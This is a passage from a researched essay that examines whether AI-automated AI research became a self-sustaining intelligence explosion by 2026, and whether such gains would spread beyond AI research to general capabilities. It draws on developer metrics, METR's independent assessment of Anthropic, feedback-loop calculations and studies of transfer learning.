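However good the second part becomes, A can't rise above A₁. The first doubling of A₂ cuts the total cost by a quarter, while a hundredfold improvement cuts it only by about half. Acceleration stops because a better A₂ helps AI improve A₂ further only by raising overall efficiency, and that effect weakens as A₂ grows. As the last column shows, it is about 50 times weaker by the time A₂ reaches 200 than at the start.

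This is the same arithmetic as the limit of 1/(1−f), applied to training compute rather than researchers' time. A company could face both limits at once. Automating all the research on the second part would remove the human limit there, but the limit of A₁ would remain.

Some parts also have little room to improve. A *kernel* is a small program that performs one frequently used calculation on a chip. A kernel that already runs at half the chip's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as in making finished models run faster, and less with new model architectures. A spurt could resume if AI learned to improve the part that was limiting progress. Several spurts in quick succession might look like one continuous explosion.

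### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows how large the gap between a part and the whole can be. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the models build on the most promising ones. The system sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on, so the feedback loop already exists on a small scale.

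Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. This made an important kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

A 23% speed-up cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%. If that saved 1% of total training time, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of that total, and even an infinitely fast version would have made training only about 6% faster. Algorithmic efficiency has recently improved threefold a year, or 1% about every three days, so the gain equalled about three days of ordinary progress.

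AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and it made another kernel, which performs the attention calculation in transformer models, up to 32.5% faster. Many such gains could add up, but if AI made every part of Gemini's training 23% faster, that would still equal only about ten weeks of progress at the recent rate. For an explosion, AI would have to keep finding new improvements after the first ones.

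Later results are larger. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a similar system at Meta that writes kernels for several types of AI chip, and reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads and a fall in development time from weeks to hours. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the first announcement, reports that the system has become a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The system also found better rules for managing a cache, a store of frequently used data, in two days, whereas earlier work of this kind had taken people months.

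According to the update, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models while also improving the model's quality. A twofold gain equals more than seven months of progress at the recent rate. Google might not be able to double Gemini's training speed, because specialists had already optimized its code heavily, and the update gives no new figure for Gemini's total training time. AlphaEvolve became generally available in July 2026, according to a note added to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), so many more companies can now look for similar gains.

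People still do much of the work around each search. They describe the problem and supply a starting program, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. In AI safety, researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that the search closed about half of the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best possible one. But the researchers first had to design an environment, try a small run, and work out why the results were worse on measures that the search hadn't optimized. They then started a larger run, which often had new faults to fix. A faster search would shorten only the time between these steps.

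## Do the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show that it has begun?

AI is already speeding up AI research. In November 2026, outside investigators estimated that one developer, Anthropic, was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until late 2025, mostly because of AI. But nobody has shown that this acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the company stopped adding chips and staff. Rough calculations suggest that the feedback from better AI to faster research was still too weak for that in 2026, though the size of the shortfall varies between them.

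### What the developers report

The most familiar measure is the share of code that AI writes. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also reports that each engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because a line count measures quantity rather than quality.

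Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how eight times as much code would affect research. If each new line is as good and as concise as the lines people wrote before 2025, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the new code is as good and as concise. If AI needs twice as many lines as a person for the same job, eight times the code is only four times the software.

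A second Anthropic figure measures research more directly. The company rates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

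But the index doesn't measure how much faster research goes. In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic notes that it used its own models for the ratings. AI's share of the work can also rise because it takes on extra work that nobody would have paid a person to do. If people finished 100 projects, as before, and Claude led 35 minor ones on top, Claude's share would be 26%, although the important research had not sped up.

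Anthropic has also published results from internal tests, which no outsider has audited. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, a rise of 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model tries to make a training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the program's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In a third test, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview made a better research decision than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This result bears most directly on research taste, the skill that the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues lacked.

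OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Its post *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. According to GovAI's summary, OpenAI's systems routinely complete such tasks. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents between four and eight hours. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can solve.

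How much these interventions slow research depends on how long they take. If a person spends half an hour rescuing a task that would have taken them six hours to do alone, they can supervise twelve such tasks in the time they used to spend on one. If they spend three hours, they can supervise only two.

### Staff estimates and controlled trials

AI companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the report Anthropic published with the model, technical staff put their productivity gain at about four times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October 2026, users of Anthropic's best internal model put theirs at around 12 times in informal Slack polls, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and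 a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the earlier claim would mean that AI is as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls this very unlikely.

Controlled trials have found much smaller effects. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on experienced open-source developers' tasks, and the developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR (2026) estimates that in a later trial, some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no effect. The later trial also missed developers and tasks that AI may have sped up much more, so METR thinks AI probably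 did speed up such work by late 2025 but can't say by how much.

These trials measured work on existing software, not AI research, and newer models are much better. But the trials are still a good reason to discount the polls, because METR found in the first one that developers' estimates of their own speed-up could be quite unreliable.

### The public trends

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Multiplying effective compute by a given factor adds a fixed number of points to the score. A straight line on the index over time therefore means exponential growth in effective compute, and an intelligence explosion would bend the line upwards.

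Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the rise in the best score at about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. This acceleration came too early for automated research to explain much of it, since AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025. The rate has been nearly constant since then. Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra gives the model a score of 167 in September 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, or about 16 points a year.

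METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, have been growing faster. They had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the update, notes that METR had already suspected a faster trend after 2024 but had only six data points for it.

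The time horizon can't show whether progress sped up again during 2026. METR estimated the horizon of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable because its tests contain very few tasks that long. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the curve METR fits to its successes and failures doesn't fall to 50% within the tested range. The horizon then has to be extrapolated, and one more success or failure can change it a lot. To measure longer horizons, METR would need tasks lasting days or weeks, which are expensive to create because skilled people have to do them first.

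In May 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might be the start of an AI-driven acceleration, but that it was too early to tell. Mythos was a single model, and Anthropic might have trained it with an unusually large amount of compute. Outsiders could not check this, because developers had stopped publishing how much compute they used.

### Anthropic's test for a doubling

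Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's precautions to what its models can do, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. In practice, the company asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Its Risk Report of August 2026 concluded that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because its models had become too good for its most concrete tests to measure further improvement.

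The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was a factor of just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR, which read both versions, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

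The most thorough outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff, equivalent to two and a half people full-time, worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on training compute, staff numbers, algorithmic efficiency and the scores of unreleased models.

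METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It based this mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which answers the doubt Todd raised in May.

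METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Researchers told METR that AI mostly helped by assisting people, not by doing research alone. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, a company moving at twice its old pace would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would therefore have sped up its progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than the doubling measured against the past.

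The comparison with the past also depends on choices METR had to make. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that reasonable alternatives gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledges that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that an index based on easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement.

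This helps explain why the public index still looks straight. One company can speed up by catching up with its rivals while the industry's best score rises as steadily as before. The public index also leaves out Anthropic's newest models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. Three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October make that reading much harder to defend.

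Mowshowitz also lists the estimates that came just before METR's 1.9. The system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's estimate, gave at least 1.5, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku one because METR added data from unreleased models, so the apparent rapid acceleration within weeks partly reflects better information about the same months.

The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had probably crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

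Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but this conclusion is especially hard to judge because METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its own policy.

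### How strong the loop has to be

Even a true doubling wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to estimate how close it is, using three numbers:

- the **return to research**, r, which they put at about 1;
- the **productivity gain**, which is how much more research a company gets done when its models improve by one point on the Epoch index;
- the **capability elasticity**, which is how much the index rises when algorithmic efficiency improves. They estimate it at 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

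The loop sustains itself if the product of the three is greater than 1. If one extra point makes research 15% more productive, then with an r of 1, algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, so the 15% gain adds about one point, enough to replace the original. If the productivity gain is smaller, each trip round the loop adds less than the one before, and the effect fades.

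The threshold is therefore about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet the threshold.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. If AI has since made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, the average gain is 9% per point, because sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply to about four. That is below the threshold, but it is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, so it could be higher for the newest models.

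Two weeks later, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that less than a doubling would be enough.

The two estimates differ mainly because they serve different purposes. Naam's chart of the loop's strength refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so they disagree about its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues deliberately used a productivity figure that they think is very likely too high and found that even this wasn't enough, so their gap is closer to a minimum than to a best guess. Naam relies on evidence of diminishing returns at each step and on OpenAI's data, which he takes to show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. If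 the model's other two numbers stay the same, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak means a gain of 1.5% to 3% per point. Over the same 16 points, AI would have made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times.

In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more agents in parallel won't close the gap. Many agents can solve many problems quickly, but in experiments their advantage on harder problems shrinks fast as their number grows. He concedes that there is little data.

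METR's assessment came out after both estimates and can help choose between them, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. Suppose more chips and researchers raise the index by one point, and the loop adds another half-point for each point gained. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two points. Progress is twice as fast as without the loop, but only while the company keeps adding chips and researchers.

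A loop's strength, s, is the product of the three numbers. Once its effects have fully accumulated, the loop multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1−s). METR's central estimate, with AI responsible for 80% of the acceleration, corresponds to a strength of about 0.4.

| Basis of the estimate | Strength of the loop | Productivity gain per index point | Gain over 16 points | Pace compared with no loop |
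|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.5% to 3% | 1.3 to 1.6 times | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
| METR's doubling, 80% of it due to AI | 0.4 | 6% | 2.7 times | 1.7 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.56 | 9% | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| Threshold | 1 | 15% | 12 times | Keeps rising |

If METR's central estimate is right, the loop at Anthropic is at least twice as strong as Naam thought, but it would still have to become two and a half times as strong to sustain itself. But METR's estimate is uncertain enough to cover most of that disagreement. An acceleration of 1.3 would mean a strength of just under 0.2, which is within Naam's range, and an acceleration of 3 would mean a little over 0.5.

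This conversion can't rule out that the loop has already crossed the threshold, because it assumes that the loop's strength has been constant for a while, and under that assumption every finite speed-up gives a value below 1. If the loop had become self-sustaining in September, the pace would hardly have changed by October.

The 12-fold gain in the last row happens to match what Anthropic's staff reported in October, but the match is not good evidence that the company has reached the threshold. The polls are weak, and the staff were using models that probably score well above Opus 4.8, so the gain they reported is spread over more than 16 points.

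### What a slow start would look like

A loop that has only just become self-sustaining would be hard to see. In the earlier example with an r of 1.2, algorithmic progress that starts at the recent rate of threefold a year would be only about 11% faster after a year. At an elasticity of 6.5, algorithms contribute about seven points a year to the index, and growing training compute contributes most of the rest. An 11% increase in the algorithmic part would therefore add less than one point a year, less than the difference between Epoch's estimates of the trend.

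| Measure | Latest result | What a slow start would show | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of merged code | Over 80% | A rise towards 100%, then no further change | Any good coding tool |
| Research that Claude leads | 26% | A steady rise while people's remaining work shrinks | Extra projects of little value |
| OpenAI's research agents | Days-long tasks, often with human help | Longer tasks with fewer interventions | Better training on tasks of that kind |
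| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 14 to 16 points a year | An extra point a year or less at first | Normal variation between models |
| METR's time horizon | At least 16 hours | Doubling times that keep getting shorter | A one-time change in training methods, as may have happened in 2024 |
| Anthropic's pace of progress | 1.9 times the earlier rate | A factor that passes 2 and keeps rising | A slow earlier period, or more spending on research |

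The public index rules out an explosion that is already well under way. If AI progress as a whole were ten times as fast as in 2025, the best score would rise by about 150 points in a year. Naam is right that nothing like this has happened, but his argument is much weaker against an explosion that has started slowly.

The developers' automation figures have the opposite problem. They are rising quickly, as they would early in an explosion, but they would also rise if AI automated the routine parts of research but could not then automate the rest. Anthropic's measure of its pace of progress comes closest to testing the loop directly, because it measures results instead of how people work. Its next few values will be more informative than the latest one. If the factor levels off near two while the company keeps adding chips, the loop is amplifying other inputs. If it rises to three and then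 four without faster growth in those inputs, the case for self-sustaining acceleration becomes much stronger.

### The missing data

The biggest gap in the calibration is the productivity gain per index point, for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence. They would like a randomized trial of the value of extra capability. The Decoder reports that METR would also find it extremely informative to compare the same researchers working with and without AI, but that such an experiment is hard to organize.

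A trial could compare an old model with a new one instead. If the models were one point apart and the loop were at the threshold, researchers would be 15% more productive with the new one, a difference METR's developer trials would have been too imprecise to detect. If the models were 16 points apart, the new one would make researchers 12 times as productive as the old one at the threshold, four times on the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, and at most 1.6 times on Naam's. Even a fairly small trial could distinguish these results. Researchers might also be more willing to work with an older model than with no AI. The trial still wouldn't measure delays caused by a shortage of compute for experiments, so its result would be an upper limit on the productivity gain for the company as a whole.

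Developers could publish other missing numbers without running an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, which outsiders need in order to tell how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. They also ask what share of technical advances AI produces, and how much of their research spending companies put into staff, experiments and running AI systems.

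The last of these matters most for interpreting METR's result. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also speed up research by running many more agents, and OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the compute share of its coding agents shows how quickly that spending can grow. Suppose a company used to triple both its research effort and its algorithmic efficiency every year, which gives an r of 1. If efficiency now grows ninefold a year, progress is twice as fast. But if effort, including the agents, now also grows 27-fold a year, r is only two thirds, and tripling efficiency takes more than three times the effort.

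The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their data cover spending in general and can't show what happened inside Anthropic during 2026. METR saw the company's spending on AI agents over time, but the public version of its assessment doesn't give enough detail for anyone else to calculate r. If Anthropic's promised report included those spending figures alongside the pace of progress, outsiders could begin to tell whether the company is getting more from its resources or simply using more of them.

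## Would an explosion in AI research lead to general AI?

If AI-driven research became self-sustaining while AI was still poor at law, medicine and management, AI would get better at AI research very quickly. Some of the gains would probably reach other fields, but they might arrive slowly or miss some fields altogether, so an intelligence explosion could end without producing general AI.

Gains could spread to other fields in two ways. A skill learned in one field could help in another, as when a model that has learned to test its code also double-checks the contracts it drafts. Automated researchers could also find a better training method, which developers could then use to teach models medicine or law. Such a method could make it ten times cheaper to train a model in law, even if practice at programming didn't improve its legal skill.

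### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. Better algorithms improve both, but only narrow capabilities speed up further research. This feedback loop therefore wouldn't slow down if AI never got better at, say, running hospitals, and a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency need not speed up anything else.

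The effect on broad capabilities depends on the *pass-through*, the percentage by which they rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The pass-through can change as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues measure this with the *superelasticity*, the percentage change in the pass-through when efficiency rises by 1%. If the superelasticity is zero, each 1% gain in efficiency raises broad capabilities by the same percentage, and if it is negative, each gain raises them by less than the one before.

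With p as the exponent in the standard growth equation and s as the superelasticity, broad progress accelerates only if:

p + s > 1

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 2^(p−1) and the pass-through by 2^s. The growth rate of broad capability is the growth rate of efficiency times the pass-through, so each doubling multiplies it by 2^(p+s−1), which is greater than 1 only when p + s is greater than 1.

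For example, take the earlier case in which r was 1.2 and p was 1.1, and suppose that the pass-through starts at 1%. After ten doublings, algorithms are about a thousand times as efficient, and their growth rate is twice what it was at the start. Broad capabilities could be doing any of the following:

| Superelasticity | Pass-through after ten doublings | Total rise in broad capability | Growth rate of broad capability compared with the start |
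|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,000 times | 2 times |
| −0.05 | 0.7% | 350 times | 1.4 times |
| −0.1 | 0.5% | 150 times | The same |
| −0.2 | 0.25% | 43 times | Half |
| −0.5 | 0.03% | 7 times | One sixteenth |

A superelasticity that stays negative also caps broad capability. At −0.2, capability could never rise more than about 150-fold, even if algorithms became infinitely efficient. At −0.5, the cap is about sevenfold.

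But general AI is a level of ability, so it can arrive even if broad progress is slowing. Suppose it requires broad capability to rise a hundredfold. With a superelasticity of zero, a hundredfold gain in efficiency is enough. At −0.2, the gain must be about 300,000-fold, which is well within the 12 orders of magnitude of improvement that Forethought thinks might remain in software. At −0.5, software improvements alone never raise capability that far.

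Nobody has measured the superelasticity for broad AI capabilities, but Cunningham and colleagues guess that it is close to zero, because the relation between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index has held steady across many orders of magnitude. But most benchmarks consist of tasks whose answers are easy to score, so the index is a poor guide to skills such as management or negotiation. The guess also depends on the assumption that better algorithms affect capabilities in the same way as more chips, which there is reason to doubt given the evidence on small and large models.

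They also give a reason the superelasticity could be negative. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems, so ordinary scaling might make AI better than human researchers at improving algorithms while a lack of data holds it back in other areas.

They acknowledge that the division into narrow and broad is a strong simplification. An explosion confined to easily checked tasks might solve famous mathematical problems and find new materials through computational chemistry, while progress on messier work stayed slow.

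### Skills that need practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that gains would stay narrow because people and machines get good at most things only by practising on real problems. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects that AI improving itself inside an isolated data centre would score better and better on its own tests without a matching improvement in what it could do outside.

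As evidence, he points to how uneven AI still is. It can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but can't practise law, and it sometimes loses at tic-tac-toe. He adds that at Mechanize, one engineer spends about a week building a training exercise that corrects a single observed weakness in a leading model. If skills transferred easily, developers wouldn't need to correct weaknesses one at a time.

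On this account, AI has improved so much at programming because the internet is full of code. Public code is the work itself, whereas the text about most other jobs only describes the work. Claude, for instance, can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours creating the missing programming data. He thinks most other jobs are in that position today.

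More efficient learning wouldn't solve this, he argues, because no method can learn from data that doesn't exist. One problem with simulated practice is that AI can't reliably score work it doesn't yet understand. Even in programming, according to Reed, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-bench. Another is that some of the information doesn't exist until people act. For example, a company finds out which product its customers prefer when they choose one, and no simulation can contain choices nobody has made yet.

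Reed calls some of this a guess, and he denies only that automated research would quickly produce *superintelligence* in every field, with AI that can cure Alzheimer's disease or run one of the world's largest companies. General AI only has to match skilled people, most of whom learn their jobs from a few years of training and practice. His claim that no relevant data exists is also too strong for many of those jobs. Accountants, for example, leave detailed records of what they did and whether the figures balanced.

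AI companies are part of the economy. They have customers, and Reed accepts that a company can learn from its own use of AI in programming and in some marketing, communications and legal work. He also accepts that it could recreate parts of the economy for practice, for instance by building factories and paying the workers to wear cameras, but he argues that the explosion would then go only as fast as this slow and expensive work.

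How slowly AI learns a task depends on how long the results of its decisions take to appear. A thousand copies of an AI system can handle a thousand customer complaints at once and learn by evening which replies worked. They can also make a thousand hiring decisions at once, but if a bad hire takes a year to show, adding copies won't make the first lesson come any sooner. Reed's argument therefore applies much more to running a company than to bookkeeping. The fields with the slowest feedback could delay general AI long after AI had mastered the rest.

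### Measures that rise while abilities lag

Even an infinite value on one measure of AI wouldn't guarantee general AI. Ord shows that if one measure covers a single domain and another covers many, the first can go to infinity while the second stays finite. The asymptote is then only the date when AI has effectively solved that one domain. Similarly, in the superelasticity example, infinitely efficient algorithms raise broad capability only 150-fold.

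Reliability is a simple example. A system might improve from one mistake every hundred tasks to one every thousand, then one every million. The average number of tasks between mistakes can go to infinity, but even then the system would only have reached 100% accuracy on tasks of that kind.

Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean that an AI system could do routine professional computer work of any length without failing. Ord points out that the system might still lack creativity, or the ability to learn on the job and from few examples, because the tests don't measure those. Other systems might also solve much harder problems with far less compute.

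Effective compute might be an equally limited measure. Ord isn't sure that current training methods would make AI good at every intellectual task, even with unlimited compute. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks that can be scored automatically, and progress could level off in fields without such tasks. Training data also omits much of what people know, especially knowledge that is hard to put into words or depends on context.

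### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, is an example of rapid self-improvement that stayed within its domain. It started with only the rules of a game and played against itself. It learned from the results which positions and moves tended to lead to a win, and as it got stronger, it produced better games to learn from. AlphaZero became better than any person at chess, shogi and Go without studying human games. DeepMind trained a separate version for each game, and each version could play only that game.

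AlphaZero's skill was narrow, but the same training procedure worked for chess, shogi and Go. The comparison with automated AI research fails because AlphaZero improved only its play, using a learning procedure that people had designed. An automated AI researcher improves training procedures, and a better procedure may work in fields where the researcher itself has no skill.

AlphaZero also started with only the rules of one game, whereas a language model starts with some knowledge of almost every field. An explosion in AI research would therefore need to strengthen abilities that language models already have in a weak form, which may be easier than creating them from nothing.

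But AlphaZero's method needed exact rules and a clear winner. It worked for chess and Go because both games have these, but it couldn't have worked for diplomacy or nursing. Training methods discovered by automated researchers could have the same limitation. They might work very well in every field with a reliable way to score performance and much less well elsewhere, which would leave AI superhuman at many tasks but still not general.

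### Research aimed at general abilities

AI companies could tell their automated researchers to work on whatever keeps AI from being general. Two obvious targets are sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from each example, and continual learning, which lets a system keep learning while people use it. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI could also become general without a deliberate effort. A narrow system working to improve its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates the model during use, and narrow progress would then quickly become broad.

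With such an algorithm, the lack of training data would matter less. AI could start a new job as a person does, knowing the theory but making beginner's mistakes, and learn from its first few hundred cases.

Reed doubts that isolated researchers could develop this algorithm, because they would need a wide variety of real problems to tell a good way of learning from a bad one. But AI companies already have many kinds of problem, including games, unfamiliar software, programming languages and scientific data. They could train a system on most of these and measure how quickly it learned the ones they withheld. An algorithm that learned those quickly would probably learn bookkeeping quickly too. The test would be less informative about work in which results take months to appear, since nearly all the withheld problems would give quick feedback.

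AI could also correct weaknesses one at a time, as Mechanize does, but much faster. If each weakness took an engineer a week, correcting 10,000 would take one engineer about 200 years. Ten thousand AI engineers could do it in a week, or perhaps a day if they worked faster than people. This approach wouldn't require skills to transfer between tasks. But each exercise needs a reliable way to score the answers, so the work would be quick for spreadsheets but slow for psychotherapy. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help design such exercises, although developers are only beginning to learn how to build good ones.

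Past progress also gives some reason to expect gains to spread. As developers scaled up language model training, many abilities improved together, including some that nobody had specifically worked on. Reed himself quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang as saying that "we used to get bundles of capabilities with each scale". A software explosion would raise effective compute much further, so it might produce more of these bundles.

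Wang also argues that developers now have to work for each capability separately. Reed adds, citing the researchers Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, that much of what looks like algorithmic progress came from better data. If so, part of the measured rise in efficiency came from collecting or selecting good examples, and automated researchers might struggle to repeat it in fields where such examples are scarce.

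Benchmark results can't easily show which description is right. In Interconnects, Lambert explains that AI companies treat popular benchmarks as goals. The companies don't train on the test questions, but they may pay thousands to millions of dollars for training data that looks almost identical. A model's scores in programming, law and medicine could therefore rise together because the company bought data for all three.

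### Training on one field and testing on others

Controlled experiments avoid this problem by training a model in one field and testing how well its skills transfer to others. The results depend heavily on how similar the fields are.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics showed no matching gains elsewhere. The training method seemed to matter most, so the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in different ways. Some versions learned to copy worked solutions, while another learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct answer.

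Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the model's average mathematics score from 28% to 54% and its programming score from 30% to 41%. Its score on a test of medical knowledge and reasoning rose only from 37.6% to 40.2%. Training the model to copy worked solutions worsened its performance outside reasoning tasks. In one version, its average score on tests of skills such as answering questions in conversation and following instructions fell from 46% to 21%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 53%.

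Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. All the versions, even those that got worse at other things, improved on a planning test from 11% to between 65% and 69%. The original model had only learned to continue text, so training may simply have taught it to answer in the expected form.

*Breaking Barriers*, by Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), is more pessimistic. Hu and colleagues compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9% in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.2% in the others. They then trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each, using mathematics for one, programming for another and knowledge-heavy questions for the third. Training on mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but neither helped with legal, financial or medical questions. Training on the knowledge-heavy questions improved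 both mathematics and programming.

This pattern is evidence against an explosion in AI research leading to general AI. Skills spread from messy fields to orderly ones but not the other way, and AI research would mainly provide practice in mathematics and programming, which are orderly. But the small model had only 1.5 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as the model Huan and colleagues trained. It may have learned too little about law or medicine for better reasoning to help in those fields.

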